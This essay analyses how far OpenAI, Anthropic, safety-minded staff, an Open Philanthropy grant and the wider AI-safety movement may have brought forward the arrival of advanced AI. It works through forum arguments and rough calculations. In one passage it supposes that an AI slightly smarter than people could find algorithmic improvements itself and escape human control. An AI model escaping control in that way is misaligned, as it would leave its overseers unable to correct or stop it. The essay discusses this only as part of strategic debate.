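This answer stops the argument from becoming a defence of OpenAI, but it concedes more than the author acknowledged. If the gap is fixed, OpenAI neither added nor removed preparation time. The lost 3 to 7 years all come from the period before language models, and how bad the loss is depends on what alignment researchers would have done with them.

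Even the researchers disagree about that. One told Alexander that the case for acceleration had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing worth experimenting on, but no longer did. An AI safety researcher among his readers countered that there were systems worth studying even then, since nobody yet understood what goes on inside the image classifier AlexNet or the game-playing program AlphaZero, both from the 2010s. If that researcher is right, the dead ends were partly a matter of choice, and a longer wait for language models would have left time for useful work.

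ChatGPT probably did little to make researchers start their work sooner. A commenter under Critch's post pointed out that researchers had already been doing good work with text-davinci-002, and that ChatGPT had not changed their methods much. ChatGPT did get the public and governments to start paying attention, but the same commenter thought this did not justify the resulting surge of investment in more powerful AI. Someone else replied that the excitement and the money were bound to come eventually, and that it was better for them to come early, while there was more time to rein AI in.

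### Is a year worth less early than late?

OpenAI made a similar case for itself in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, the statement that Alexander's essay answers. The company wanted to release gradually stronger systems so that people and institutions could adjust. It conceded that dangers such as "accelerating an unsafe race" might make it change its plans. Alexander objected that a company serious about gradual change would wait after each release until society had adapted, but OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November, helped Microsoft with Bing in February and was about to announce GPT-4.

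He then gave the arguments he suspected lay behind the statement, all for the view that losing years now can gain more valuable time later. A careful lab with a two-year lead can slow down for two years at some point without falling behind careless rivals. If it waits to do so until dangerous systems are close, alignment researchers get two more years with the systems that matter rather than with weak chatbots. Research now may also use up the easy improvements in method, so that later progress depends on huge computers, which are slow to build and hard to hide. Otherwise, an AI slightly smarter than people might find those improvements by itself and escape human control. And if a limited disaster is going to alarm governments into acting, it is better for it to happen five years before the truly dangerous systems arrive than five months before.

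Alexander was sceptical of all this. He argued that a lead cannot be saved for later if rivals erase it within months, that the researchers he knew already had more than enough to study, and that the plan fails if a single company or government misbehaves at the end. One reader noticed that he had hardly answered the point about using up the easy improvements, which is another form of the hardware overhang argument.

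In his 2022 comment, Christiano, who had by then left OpenAI, wrote that OpenAI had meaningfully accelerated AI and had not adequately considered the harm of doing so, which he thought significant. He knew firsthand that safety-minded colleagues had objected to decisions that sped up AI, and that the dispute had contributed to many departures, though not directly to his own. Yet he also thought that LessWrong greatly overestimated the harm, and that OpenAI's other effects, good or bad, probably mattered more. He called the community's numbers debatable at best and often wildly overconfident, but gave no estimate of his own for how far OpenAI had moved the date.

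In hindsight, Christiano believed the overhang had been real. Faster progress meant that AI would arrive while computing power was more expensive, which would slow later progress. He guessed that this benefit outweighed all the direct work safety researchers would have done if AI had progressed more slowly five years earlier. When a reader asked how he could say this and still call the argument for acceleration wrong, he answered that other disadvantages were larger still, chiefly that the safety community had less time to grow.

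He gave no figures, but some arithmetic shows how growth could outweigh the rest. If the safety field grows by 30% a year, it does about 2% of a decade's work in the first year and about 25% in the last. If AGI comes a year early, the field loses that last year. This holds only if the field grows regardless of how fast AI advances. If people join because AI is becoming impressive, slower AI progress also slows the field's growth, and an extra year gains much less. Christiano stated that the field had been growing independently of interest in AI, and at least one person agreed in a reply, but neither offered evidence.

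He also guessed that each year of acceleration reduces humanity's chance of survival by less than one percentage point. He gave no support for this figure, which is only an upper limit. At that limit, the 3 to 7 years of acceleration would reduce the chance of survival by 3 to 7 percentage points, and with about 8 billion people alive, each point is equivalent to 80 million deaths. His estimate also gives every year the same weight, whereas Alexander and OpenAI's defenders agreed that a year just before dangerous AI is worth more than a year long before it.

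Christiano offered the figure to explain why acceleration might look acceptable to someone who cares only about people alive today, not to excuse it. About 1% of them die each year, so if advanced AI could prevent those deaths, getting it a year sooner might be worth a risk of that size. A reader objected that, even ignoring future generations, a 1% lower chance that humanity survives is far worse than the deaths of 1% of people. The reader also doubted that anyone at OpenAI reasoned this way, and thought its leaders did not believe the danger was great. Christiano did care about future generations, and said that an OpenAI focused on the long-term future should neither publish nor release better systems, and probably should not even develop them.

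### Twelve years on Metaculus

Alexander's essay contains a much larger number, twelve years. He wrote that in 2022 the forecasting site Metaculus expected human-like AI in 2040 and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, around 2043. By early 2023 its date for superintelligence was 2031, which left alignment researchers eight years instead of twenty. Alexander thought the forecasters had probably overreacted, and he did not claim that OpenAI had caused the whole change. But he reported the change directly after explaining how OpenAI's research speeds up AI, so readers could easily take the twelve years as OpenAI's speed-up.

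A speed-up is the difference between AGI's arrival dates in a world with OpenAI and a world without it, estimated using the same knowledge about both. The two Metaculus dates are forecasts for a single world, made before and after people learned more about it, so the gap between them is not a speed-up. If AGI was always going to arrive in 2033, and forecasters had said 2043 because they underestimated language models, ChatGPT could correct their mistake and move the forecast ten years earlier without changing when AGI arrives.

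The error can also run the other way. If forecasters in 2022 had foreseen everything OpenAI would do in the following year, ChatGPT's release would not have changed their forecast, even if OpenAI's work had brought AGI forward by many years. Forecasts move in response to surprises, which may come from any lab or from cheaper chips, and they can also move when the group of forecasters changes. To measure a speed-up, Metaculus would have had to ask its members, on the same day, both when they expected superintelligence and when they would have expected it if OpenAI had never existed. Alexander did not have those answers. One of his readers did guess at the speed-up itself, doubting that OpenAI had accelerated anything by more than 12 months, but gave no reasons.

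Alexander's own later forecast shows how loosely such dates follow events. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander (2026) defined AGI as AI intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. The middle half of his forecast spans 18 years, more than the whole shift on Metaculus. His median is three years later than the date Metaculus gave in 2023 for superintelligence, a far more demanding goal. That later date would not show that anyone had slowed AI down, even if the same people had made both forecasts.

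## How far did Anthropic move the date?

In 2023 a commenter guessed that Anthropic's existence had brought advanced AI forward by three to five months over the previous nine months. Nobody else seems to have published a figure for the company's own effect.

The guess appeared in a discussion of *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* (Karnofsky, 2023). Karnofsky described four kinds of work that could lower the risk from AI: alignment research, standards and monitoring, information security, and AI companies that are both successful and careful. He acknowledged that the last was highly controversial and that his readers often assumed it did more harm than good. He had reservations too, writing that a lab can do almost unlimited harm, and that until its systems are dangerous enough to threaten humanity, its leaders can nearly always argue for moving fast now to stay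 relevant later.

Karnofsky had a personal interest in Anthropic as Daniela Amodei's husband, and he had joined the company by the time the podcast host Rob Wiblin interviewed him in July 2025.

### Three to five months

The critic complained that a careful lab near the frontier (the level of the most capable models of the day) makes the leading lab hurry. Karnofsky agreed about the direction of the effect but expected it to be small in a field with many competitors, who would all feel pressure whatever any one of them did. He asked for a numerical estimate of its size.

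The critic answered that there were few competitors. Nobody else had released anything as good as OpenAI's and Anthropic's products, and Google had not been a serious player for the past seven months. Without Anthropic, the critic argued, OpenAI could have relied on ChatGPT for longer, and then on GPT-4 without the plugins and code-running tool it soon added. Now OpenAI would also have to respond to a new version of Claude, Anthropic's model, that could take in about 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. The critic estimated Anthropic's total effect at two significant product features and three to five months, and said the months came mostly from earlier releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The estimate left out effects the critic could not quantify, such as the extra pressure to make large models cheaper.

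The critic distrusted the excuse that others would have done the same thing anyway, because it assumes too much certainty about what would have happened. One more strong company also shows investors and rivals that competition is possible. The warning about certainty is fair, but the critic's own counterfactual is just as uncertain. OpenAI had a reason to hurry even without Anthropic, because it could see that Google, though slow to release products, had powerful models and might release one at any time. The critic also did not say what Anthropic's founders would have done instead. If they had stayed at OpenAI, they might have made its models better sooner or argued for holding them back.

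The estimate of three to five months (13 to 22 weeks) also looks high beside the estimates for ChatGPT. In the argument over RLHF, Christiano's critic ended up estimating that ChatGPT had advanced timelines by 12 to 24 weeks in total, including its effect on the race between companies. Anthropic's critic attributed about as much to Anthropic, mostly for causing ChatGPT and GPT-4 to be released somewhat earlier.

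### Is an early release a lower bound?

Karnofsky's first objection was, in effect, that releasing a product a month early brings transformative AI (his term for AI powerful enough to transform society) forward by much less than a month. He thought this was fairly clear from other technologies, whose progress would have changed little if particular products had come out at different times.

The critic thought that releasing a product N months early would bring transformative AI forward by more than N months. On this view, an earlier product brings investment, demand for chips and talented people into the field sooner, better AI helps to build still better AI, and these effects compound. The critic added that ChatGPT was not an ordinary product, because it had changed the prospects of OpenAI and of the whole industry.

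Karnofsky replied that everything on this list would almost certainly happen at some point before transformative AI anyway. If all of it happens three months sooner, it's hard to see how the final result could come more than three months sooner. That was true of Conjecture's exponential curve, and it holds more generally whenever the speed of progress depends only on how capable AI already is, as it might if AI did the research or if each product paid for the next. Let c be the level of capability and f(c) the speed of progress at that level:

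time from one level to another = ∫ dc / f(c)

If a product is released N months early, AGI also comes exactly N months early, however strong the feedback is, because the time between the two does not change. If progress also depends on something that improves independently, such as the price of chips, the hardware overhang makes the shift smaller than N months. Under compounding, N is therefore an upper bound in both cases.

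The result can exceed N only if the early release changes f, for instance by drawing in a rival that would otherwise never have entered. The critic's remark about encouraging other players suggests such an effect. If AGI were otherwise five years away, a lasting 5 to 9% rise in the speed of progress would be enough to bring it forward by three to five months. But the critic offered no evidence of any rise, and an early release does not by itself imply one.

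Karnofsky's next objection was that the comparison should keep GPT-4's release date fixed. He read New York Times reporting as implying that OpenAI had rushed out functions it would otherwise have released with GPT-4. If so, Anthropic could have affected at most the period of less than four months when the public had ChatGPT but not GPT-4. Research would have continued during those months, and the companies that mattered most already had enough money to work at nearly full speed.

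This objection doesn't fully answer the critic, who had claimed that GPT-4 came out early too. But the critic gave no evidence for that claim, and much of the estimate depends on it. If OpenAI heard that a rival had a chat window, it could quickly add one to an existing model. It had less room to bring GPT-4 forward, because that model took much longer to build.

If GPT-4's release date is held fixed, the effect of an earlier ChatGPT on investment depends on how investors behave. They might take a certain amount of time to commit money after the first AI product to cause a sensation, so an earlier ChatGPT would bring investment forward. Or they might respond to the quality and earnings of the best available AI, and GPT-4 would then have drawn much the same investment on the same date. Karnofsky guessed that the truth lay between the two, and pointed out that image generators such as Midjourney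 were attracting investors at the same time.

He also argued that a later ChatGPT would have meant later attention from policymakers. Regulation may depend more on the passage of time than research does, because governments are slow to start after something alarms them. The more someone hopes to slow AI through regulation, the more they should value the early alarm. Earlier attention offsets some of the harm of AI arriving sooner, but it doesn't reduce the number of months by which AI came forward unless the regulation slows AI.

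Finally, he argued that circumstances had changed. In mid-2022 he had been considerably more negative about careful AI labs because he worried about the acceleration the critic described. By the time he wrote about the idea in 2023, ChatGPT was out, and he thought one more competitor could do much less additional harm. He thought the harm had kept falling since, though he remained ambivalent. This is reasonable advice about whether to support such a lab from then on, but it concedes a good deal as a reply to the estimate, because the nine months in question included the release of ChatGPT, when by his own account the danger of acceleration was greater.

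### Did Claude prompt ChatGPT?

Anthropic had a working version of Claude before ChatGPT came out but did not release it. One commenter credited the company for this, since an early release could have brought it a lot of investment and publicity. Anthropic could still have caused OpenAI to release ChatGPT earlier, but only if OpenAI knew or suspected that Anthropic had a working model.

Another commenter, who named no witness and cited no document, believed that OpenAI employees had heard about Claude's abilities. Their best guess was that OpenAI developed ChatGPT in substantial part because someone there saw or heard about an impressive demonstration of Claude. They gave this only about a 30% chance, but considered it the most likely of many possible explanations.

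Even if the story is true, it probably accounts for only part of the three to five months. Christiano expected a delay of one to four weeks if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT at all. Attributing all of that delay to the rumour about Claude and multiplying by 30% gives an expected speed-up of two to eight days. The same calculation reduces the 12 to 24 weeks estimated by Christiano's critic to about four to seven weeks. Both results are on the high side, since OpenAI might have released a similar product a little later without hearing any rumour, but they leave out any effect on GPT-4.

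Someone replying to the commenter ranked a lab's options by how much they speed up AI. From least to most, these were building nothing, building a model in complete secrecy, building one that competitors hear about, demonstrating it publicly, and releasing it to customers. Anthropic had reached the third step, with competitors aware of its model, by the time OpenAI took the fifth. The person who replied held OpenAI responsible for the wave of excitement because it chose to release ChatGPT. Someone else agreed with the ranking but warned that a step can be very harmful even when worse ones exist.

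Whether Anthropic caused a speed-up here depends only on whether OpenAI would have decided differently without it. Even if it would have, OpenAI can still be fully responsible for its decision.

How much a rumour can speed up a rival depends on what the rival still lacks. One participant observed that when the way to do something is obvious, others often need only the news that it works. When it takes a clever trick, perhaps hundreds of smart people start looking after hearing the news, but they still have to find the trick. OpenAI already had its own language models and had been training them on human ratings for years, so it didn't need a trick from Anthropic. A rumour could easily have persuaded it to release a chatbot. But if persuasion was all it needed, it was probably close to releasing one anyway, and the rumour would have saved little time.

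### What the founders did at OpenAI

A later essay on the Effective Altruism Forum makes a much larger claim because it includes events from before Anthropic existed. Its author calls the company's founders and their close colleagues "moderate accelerationists" who sped up AI and gave flawed reasons for thinking this made it safer. The essay focuses on eight people who worked at OpenAI and went on to found, lead or advise Anthropic. The author says it is not a balanced analysis.

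Most of the history in it comes from a book by the journalist Karen Hao. By her account, Dario Amodei became interested in large language models partly through safety research. His team had used human feedback to train a simulated figure to do backflips, and he wanted a model that could hold a meaningful conversation about human values. GPT-1 was too weak for this, so he and Alec Radford, who had led the work on GPT-1, developed the larger GPT-2.

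For GPT-3, Amodei wanted to use all ten thousand chips in a supercomputer that Microsoft was about to deliver, when researchers considered a few dozen a lot. Some colleagues preferred to scale up gradually. Amodei argued that OpenAI should build the model as fast as possible but delay its release, to give itself time to make the model safe before less careful competitors caught up.

OpenAI then published a good deal of information about how those competitors could follow it. In January 2020, a group that included several of Anthropic's future founders published a paper on scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance improves with its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. The GPT-3 paper came out later that year. The essay's author asks why anyone who wanted to hold competitors back would publish this research.

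Hao's account also helps answer what Google would have done alone, which the estimates for OpenAI left open. After GPT-3, Jeff Dean, who led Google's research division, urged his colleagues to pool their computing power and train one giant model. Google's leaders did not agree until ChatGPT alarmed them. Meta's leaders were not interested either. DeepMind, however, did put more resources into language models after GPT-3. A Chinese researcher told Hao that no team in China could have raised a billion dollars for such a vague goal before ChatGPT showed that it could make money.

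This supports the view that OpenAI's early bet was unusual. It's weaker evidence that the technology would have taken many more years, because Google trained PaLM before ChatGPT came out. Google lacked a single coordinated effort and the will to release a product. The essay guesses that OpenAI brought a ChatGPT-like product forward by at least a few years, and it credits Amodei's circle with removing most of the obstacles.

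Those years largely overlap with the three to seven years already attributed to OpenAI, so the two estimates cannot be added together. They also cannot be attributed to Anthropic as a company, because it did not exist when its founders built GPT-3. The estimate covers the founders' work, and it holds only if OpenAI would not have done that work without them. The essay concedes that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief advocate of scale, officially directed the work, that Radford led it jointly with Amodei, and that Altman supported it. These people would still have wanted a larger model without Amodei's circle.

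The strongest argument offered for a long delay concerns money. Microsoft was considering a $1 billion investment in OpenAI, and the last holdout was Bill Gates, who wanted an AI that could digest books and answer questions about them. In April 2019, OpenAI showed him an improved GPT-2, which persuaded him just enough for the deal to go through. If nobody had scaled up GPT-2 by then, OpenAI might not have been able to afford GPT-3. A long delay is therefore plausible, though other investors might have stepped in, or OpenAI might have found another way to impress Microsoft.

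One person who replied to the essay accepted that releasing GPT-3 had clearly accelerated timelines with no direct benefit to safety, and that Anthropic's leaders had advanced them by "some significant amount". This person still thought it was better for GPT-3 and GPT-4 to come out sooner, because the hardware overhang would have been larger with a later start.

The essayist pointed out that ChatGPT had caused Nvidia and its suppliers to invest more in chips, and admitted to not knowing how to model this. The other person agreed that the boom had advanced AI chips but thought the trade-off stayed the same: an earlier start brings AI sooner but makes the final stage slower. That conclusion seems hasty. The hardware overhang comes from chips that would have improved without AI. The more their improvement depends on the AI boom, the fewer spare chips would have been waiting for a late starter,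 and the less an early start slows the final stage. AGI then arrives earlier by a larger share of the original head start. The essayist's point therefore strengthens the case against having scaled early, though nobody in the exchange could say by how much.

### Once Anthropic was at the frontier

In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3, whose largest version consistently beat GPT-4 on Anthropic's own reported scores. According to Willison's *The new Claude 3 model family from Anthropic*, no other model had done so since GPT-4's release. Claude 3's release started an argument about whether Anthropic had broken its word. Moskovitz, an early investor, had reportedly got the impression from talking to Amodei that Anthropic had committed not to advance the frontier.

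A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Anthropic Release Claude 3, Claims Greater Than GPT-4* argued that Anthropic was misleading people about its model if Claude 3 was no better than its rivals, and about its intentions if it was better. In a later discussion, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, another commenter reported asking Anthropic directly and being told that it had no policy against releasing models significantly beyond the state of the art, and that it believed Claude 3 had been noticeably beyond it. Such a policy matters for the date because a lab that waits for its rivals to release an equally good model gives them less reason to hurry.

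*Was Releasing Claude 3 Net Negative* considered it unlikely that Claude 3 would lead OpenAI to release its next model, or later ones, any sooner. A more likely harm, it argued, was that OpenAI, with a smaller lead, would invest less in alignment. It also argued that Anthropic's presence at the frontier had improved OpenAI's safety research and commitments. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum doubted that a slightly better score on selected tests a year after GPT-4 could speed up the race much.

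A LessWrong moderator returned to the question of whether Anthropic had shortened timelines by working towards AI that does AI research. By then, OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek had both released reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. The moderator answered "at least a little", but not by much. The moderator argued that few labs were at the frontier, so Anthropic still put some pressure on OpenAI to release products with less testing. Even a company unconcerned about human extinction has ordinary reasons to delay a release, such as security flaws and bugs, and competition makes it more willing to ignore them. But Anthropic had probably leaked few research secrets. As far as the moderator knew, it had not revealed much about reasoning models until the other two companies had made the idea common knowledge.

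The moderator thought that Amodei's earlier work at OpenAI and the founding of Anthropic had probably shortened timelines significantly, but that this no longer mattered for judging the company's current plans. A more serious worry was that Anthropic might make the race worse without making it much shorter. By openly aiming for self-improving AI and a lasting advantage over others, it could encourage more companies and governments to do the same in a more hostile way.

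None of these later judgements included a number. In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, Samin said only that Anthropic's part in the race makes everyone die sooner and with a higher probability. So no later estimate has replaced the 2023 guess, which was made when Anthropic had far less influence.

One reason to expect a small speed-up is that Anthropic's rivals would gain from its departure. Karnofsky told Wiblin that rivals would be delighted if Anthropic dropped out, because they would have a better chance of winning and of hiring people who want to work at the frontier. That suggests much of Anthropic's work would continue elsewhere, but not necessarily all of it. Suppose a lab supplies a fifth of all progress towards AGI, and AGI is three years away. If four-fifths of the lab's work would happen elsewhere without it, the lab brings AGI forward by about a month and a half. If only half would,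 it brings AGI forward by four months. So even if rivals took over a large share of the work, the speed-up could be similar to the one the critic guessed in 2023. This calculation leaves out any effect the lab has on how fast its rivals choose to go.

It also assumes that the rivals would be free to continue. Samin denies that AGI is inevitable, and argues that the labs could not go on if enough people understood the danger. In 2023, Karnofsky's critic had argued that a careful lab ends up opposing any rule that would slow AI substantially, because calling loudly for a slowdown would scare off the investors and staff it needs. Karnofsky thought this far from obvious, because large companies in other industries have often supported regulation that slowed them down. If the critic was right, Anthropic could have its largest effect on the date by weakening such rules, but neither Karnofsky nor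 the critic tried to estimate that effect in months.

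## How much did safety-minded staff, researchers and grants add?

In 2023 a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum guessed that work at OpenAI by people with effective altruist or longtermist motives had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years. Longtermists want to do good mainly by improving the distant future, and many of them work on risks from AI. The commenter said their estimate was higher than those of other people they talked to.

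The commenter made this guess in an argument about Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI, which was funded by Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation. They thought it was quite likely the best grant Open Philanthropy had ever made. The grant was meant to secure a seat on OpenAI's board and a working relationship with OpenAI, and the commenter believed the resulting influence had led OpenAI to emphasize alignment more. The main drawback they could imagine was that the grant looked like an endorsement and so encouraged effective altruists to take jobs there. They thought even this was probably good on balance, except for the part of those people's work that made AI more capable.

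Someone else objected that this defence left out perhaps the most important harm, that the grant might have sped up AI. The head of Microsoft was talking about a race, and the objector thought even a tiny contribution to it could make the grant a bad one. The grant's defender answered that the $30 million had sped OpenAI up very little compared with the people who went to work there.

### Why the people could matter more than the money

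Money from one donor is as useful as money from another, and OpenAI soon had far more than the grant provided. The $1 billion that Microsoft was considering investing by 2019 was more than thirty times the size of the grant. However, the defender was judging with hindsight. In 2017 nobody knew that Microsoft would invest, and the grant could have mattered much more than its size suggests if OpenAI had been about to run out of money, though nobody in the discussion claimed that it was.

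Employees also bring ideas about what to build. A different manager, paid the same as Dario Amodei, might never have asked for the ten thousand chips he wanted for GPT-3. Still, the objector was surprised that hiring effective altruists instead of other people could have brought AGI forward so much, and some arithmetic supports that reaction. If AGI takes ten years with these employees, a speed-up of six months means that they contributed about 5% of all progress made anywhere in those ten years, after subtracting what their replacements would have done. A speed-up of three years means they contributed 23%.

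Christiano estimated that he sped up AI by a little over four days, which gives another check on the range. It would take about 42 employees like him to speed up AI by six months, and 250 for three years. Conjecture expected small accelerations to add up in this way. But Christiano also guessed that he was among the hundred people who did most to speed up AI, and if so, 250 employees can't have had as large an effect as he did. Three years is possible only if he underestimated his effect or a few employees had a much larger one. Amodei and his circle are the obvious candidates, though the commenter named nobody. The top of the range then depends on how long GPT-3 would have taken without them, which is also the main uncertainty in the estimate of three to seven years for OpenAI as a whole.

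The commenter later added that the grant had not caused most of these people to join OpenAI or to stay there. If the grant's endorsement of OpenAI accounts for a tenth of their effect, which is a made-up figure, the grant brought AGI forward by two and a half weeks to three and a half months. Even a small share of the staff's effect could be larger than the effect of the money.

How much a recruit adds also depends on who would otherwise have taken the job. A critic of a job board that lists posts at OpenAI and Anthropic worried that it sends those labs engineers much better than the next candidates. The critic added that labs can use their alignment work to look responsible, which helps them attract other idealistic engineers and avoid stricter safety rules. If so, even someone who does only alignment research can speed a lab up a little.

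In a separate discussion, a commenter argued that if fewer people who worry about AI joined or founded the leading companies, such companies would still exist, but a smaller share of their staff would care about the danger. The companies would presumably make somewhat less progress. They might also hire fewer alignment researchers, but the commenter was sceptical that this would matter much, doubting that alignment research depends on working with the most advanced models.

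### A little more speed for more work on alignment

The grant's defender argued that the grant would be an amazingly good trade if it made the race 0.001% faster but made OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment. Someone in the thread replied that the answer was sensitive to the numbers and that the real speed-up was probably far more than 0.001%. The objector liked the argument but guessed that a 0.1% speed-up would do more harm than the extra focus would do good, while admitting that a decent counterargument could change their mind.

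The trade is easier to judge in working time. Suppose AGI is ten years away and the grant moves 5% of OpenAI's employees to alignment for the whole decade. Alignment then gains half a year of work for every person OpenAI employs. But for each year sooner that AGI arrives, alignment loses a year of work from every safety researcher active at the end. Whether alignment gains on balance depends on the size of the safety field relative to OpenAI.

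| Cut in the ten-year wait | Time lost | Alignment gains if the safety field is smaller than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 53 minutes | 5,000 times OpenAI's staff |
| 0.1% | 3.7 days | 50 times OpenAI's staff |
| 5% | 6 months | OpenAI's staff |
| 30% | 3 years | A sixth of OpenAI's staff |

By this measure the objector was wrong about the 0.1% figure, since the safety field has never been close to fifty times the size of OpenAI. But the calculation treats a year of alignment work at OpenAI as equal to a year anywhere else, and the objector had doubted how much such work achieves inside an organisation that mainly builds more capable AI. It also leaves out what governments and the public could do with more time. And "5% more focused" may mean a 5% increase in OpenAI's existing alignment effort. If that was a tenth of its total effort, the increase is only half a percentage point, and every limit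 in the last column falls to a tenth of its value.

The last two rows assume the grant caused the whole speed-up of six months to three years, which its defender denied. They would be a fairer test of whether safety-minded people as a group should have worked at OpenAI. By that test the trade-off looks much worse, unless their presence moved far more than one in twenty employees into alignment work.

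Nobody in the discussion could show that the grant had increased OpenAI's focus on alignment by any particular amount. One participant concluded that the grant had apparently worked, citing OpenAI's 2023 promise to spend 20% of its computing power on alignment over four years. Someone replied that the promise was much less impressive than it sounded, because they expected 20% of OpenAI's computing power in 2023 to be a tiny fraction of what the company would have in 2027. They put the growth in computing power used for training at about 4.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would grow about 311-fold in four years, and 20% of the original amount would be 0.06% of the new one. This probably exaggerates the decline, because a company's total computing power need not grow as fast as its largest training runs. A more basic problem is that OpenAI might have made the same promise without the grant or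 the board seat.

### Karnofsky's account of the grant

Holden Karnofsky defended the grant in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, part of which a participant copied into the discussion. He said the grant was partly a way for Open Philanthropy to get a board seat for a few years and help with OpenAI's governance at a crucial early stage. He agreed that faster progress is bad if nothing else changes, but did not accept that OpenAI had been a negative force. He said OpenAI had set some important precedents and was probably much more interested in the risks than the company he guessed would otherwise be doing similar things.

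That guess also matters for the date of AGI. If a less careful company would have done much the same work at about the same time, OpenAI barely changed that date, and a grant to OpenAI changed it even less. But Karnofsky gave no reason in that answer to think the other company would have been as quick, and Google's hesitation is some evidence against it.

The transcript is garbled where Karnofsky gives his verdict on the grant. He said either that it was among Open Philanthropy's better grants or that it was among neither the better nor the worse ones. The participant who had asked for his current view concluded that Karnofsky was very uncertain. He also said that no philanthropist can avoid unintended consequences, and that the best a funder can do is study the risks beforehand and try to reduce them.

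A board seat, unlike money alone, could have slowed OpenAI down. The board showed its power in November 2023 by removing Sam Altman as chief executive. The next day, a participant in the discussion still thought the grant looked like a good bet, but worried that Altman and Greg Brockman, a fellow founder, would start a new and less careful lab, or return and remove the safety-minded directors. Another saw a substantial chance that the decision would be a major blunder and a smaller chance that it would be one of the best ever made. Altman returned within days. If he had started a new lab instead, a decision meant to make AI safer could have created another competitor.

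### What one more safety researcher adds

In *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session that Christiano ran in spring 2021, someone asked him to imagine that, a hundred years later, his research had clearly been bad for the long-term future, and to explain why. He listed several possibilities in rough order of plausibility, starting with the chance that he had crowded out people who would have done better work and ending with the chance that his research had sped up AI development. That could happen if alignment methods turned out to be necessary for building any AI that changes the world, or if they made AI more profitable and so encouraged companies to build more of it.

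Christiano thought that effective altruists often overestimated such side effects, because changing the world a lot usually takes a lot of effort. Daniel Filan, who hosts an AI safety podcast, replied that people who set out to build useful AI had probably meant well too, yet their work had a serious chance of doing enormous harm. Christiano answered that even if he tried full-time to speed up AI, which he wasn't doing, he would be "a small part of that effort". He said he made up a much larger share of the work he would be sorry to lose if AI came sooner. This comparison would fail if alignment research achieved nothing, but that would be a better reason for him to stop doing it.

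Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people work on alignment and AGI is ten years away. A new recruit adds ten years of work, but the field loses 1,000 days of work for each day they bring AGI forward. If everyone is equally productive, the recruit helps on balance if they bring AGI forward by less than about three and a half days. If the field grows to 5,000 people by the time AGI arrives, the limit falls to about 18 hours, because the lost days come at the end, when the most people are working.

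Christiano's own case is close to break-even. An average researcher who worked for four years and sped up AI as much as he did would break even if about 330 people were working on alignment when AGI arrived. If more people were, his work would have to be better than average to make up for the lost time, and it may well have been.

A commenter in the session, probably Beth Barnes, disputed the premise that a small group must have a small effect. (A participant in a later discussion attributes a comment like this one, in the same session, to Barnes, who later founded METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do.) The commenter reasoned that if people in AI safety are broadly right, they understand some important things about how AI will develop that most of the field gets wrong, so they might contribute as much as a much larger part of the field. The commenter agreed with Christiano's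 overall conclusion but suggested that he sometimes overestimated how obvious things were to other researchers.

The reply contained no figures, but a simple calculation illustrates the size of the disagreement. If safety researchers are 1% of the field and each contributes as much as anyone else, losing them all would delay an AGI ten years away by about five weeks. If each contributes ten times as much, the delay would be about a year. However, being right about the dangers of AI doesn't necessarily make someone better at building it.

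### Do new recruits still matter?

In a more recent discussion on Nikola Jurkovic's LessWrong page, one participant expected new safety researchers to speed up AI much less than earlier ones had, because AGI was no longer an unusual idea. When Yudkowsky wrote about it in 2008, few people took it seriously, so he accounted for a large share of the discussion and could influence talented readers who might go on to build it. By the time of this exchange, many employees of the leading labs already believed in AGI, and the participant thought that one more person talked into AI safety by a friend would add little to that.

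A critic replied that the argument had been more plausible before OpenAI and Anthropic existed, since both companies had close ties to safety researchers and accounted for a huge share of AI progress over the previous decade. The first participant thought this history fitted their own view, because safety people had been a small part of the field but a much larger part of the few who took AGI seriously, and so had helped start the labs. The participant thought Barnes's 2021 comment had correctly predicted this kind of acceleration, but didn't regard the matter as settled and asked for theoretical arguments or data.

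The critic distinguished people who think for themselves about advanced AI from those who talk about AGI because it has become respectable. The critic argued that the first group speeds up progress by working out what should come next, and often by building it, but doubted that the second group could do this. The critic's example was recursive self-improvement (AI that improves AI). According to the critic, most researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind still didn't take the idea seriously, but people at Anthropic did, and this had helped the company catch up from far behind.

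Anthropic's rise is suggestive, but it could have several causes, including its founders' experience leading much of the work on GPT-3 and the large amount of money investors gave them. DeepSeek's reasoning models are some evidence for the other side, since the company has no evident link to the safety community. But they followed OpenAI's, so they are better evidence that such a company can keep up with an idea than that it would have had the idea first. Barnes's comment gave no number, so its apparent success can't be used to estimate how large the earlier acceleration was or how much of it has gone away.

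The critic also thought Barnes was underestimating how much METR itself contributes to acceleration, but did not explain how. One possible route is METR's best-known graph, which tracks the length of tasks AI models can complete, measured by how long they would take a human expert. According to *Beth Barnes on the most important graph in AI right now*, models at the time of the interview had a 50% chance of completing a task that would take an expert an hour, up from about half an hour seven months earlier and 15 minutes seven months before that. Such a graph could persuade investors to spend more or give labs a target, but it could also alarm governments. If the graph permanently raised investment in AI by 1%, and investment otherwise grew by half each year, the formula used earlier for ChatGPT gives a speed-up of about nine days. Nobody in the discussion offered evidence of how much investment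 the graph had attracted.

Finally, the critic argued that counting only the research safety people did on more capable models gives a small estimate of their effect, because it leaves out their part in creating the labs. With that included, the critic thought the community was responsible for a very significant fraction of the decade's progress.

A rare founder can dominate the average effect of new recruits. If one recruit in a thousand starts a lab that brings AGI forward by three years, that alone averages about 26 hours of acceleration per recruit. In the example with 5,000 alignment researchers at the end, this exceeds the 18 hours at which recruiting an average researcher stops being worthwhile. The first participant could answer that a new lab would now enter a crowded field and move the date much less than OpenAI did. That is plausible, and it would make the next recruit less risky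 than earlier ones.

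## How far did the safety movement as a whole move the date?

Estimates for the whole movement should be larger than estimates for any one lab or group of staff, because removing the movement from history removes its rare founders as well as its ordinary recruits. Commenters have mentioned figures from under four years to forty. Nearly all of these come from a 2023 discussion under *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, where readers tried to work out what Habryka had meant by a "quite large" effect.

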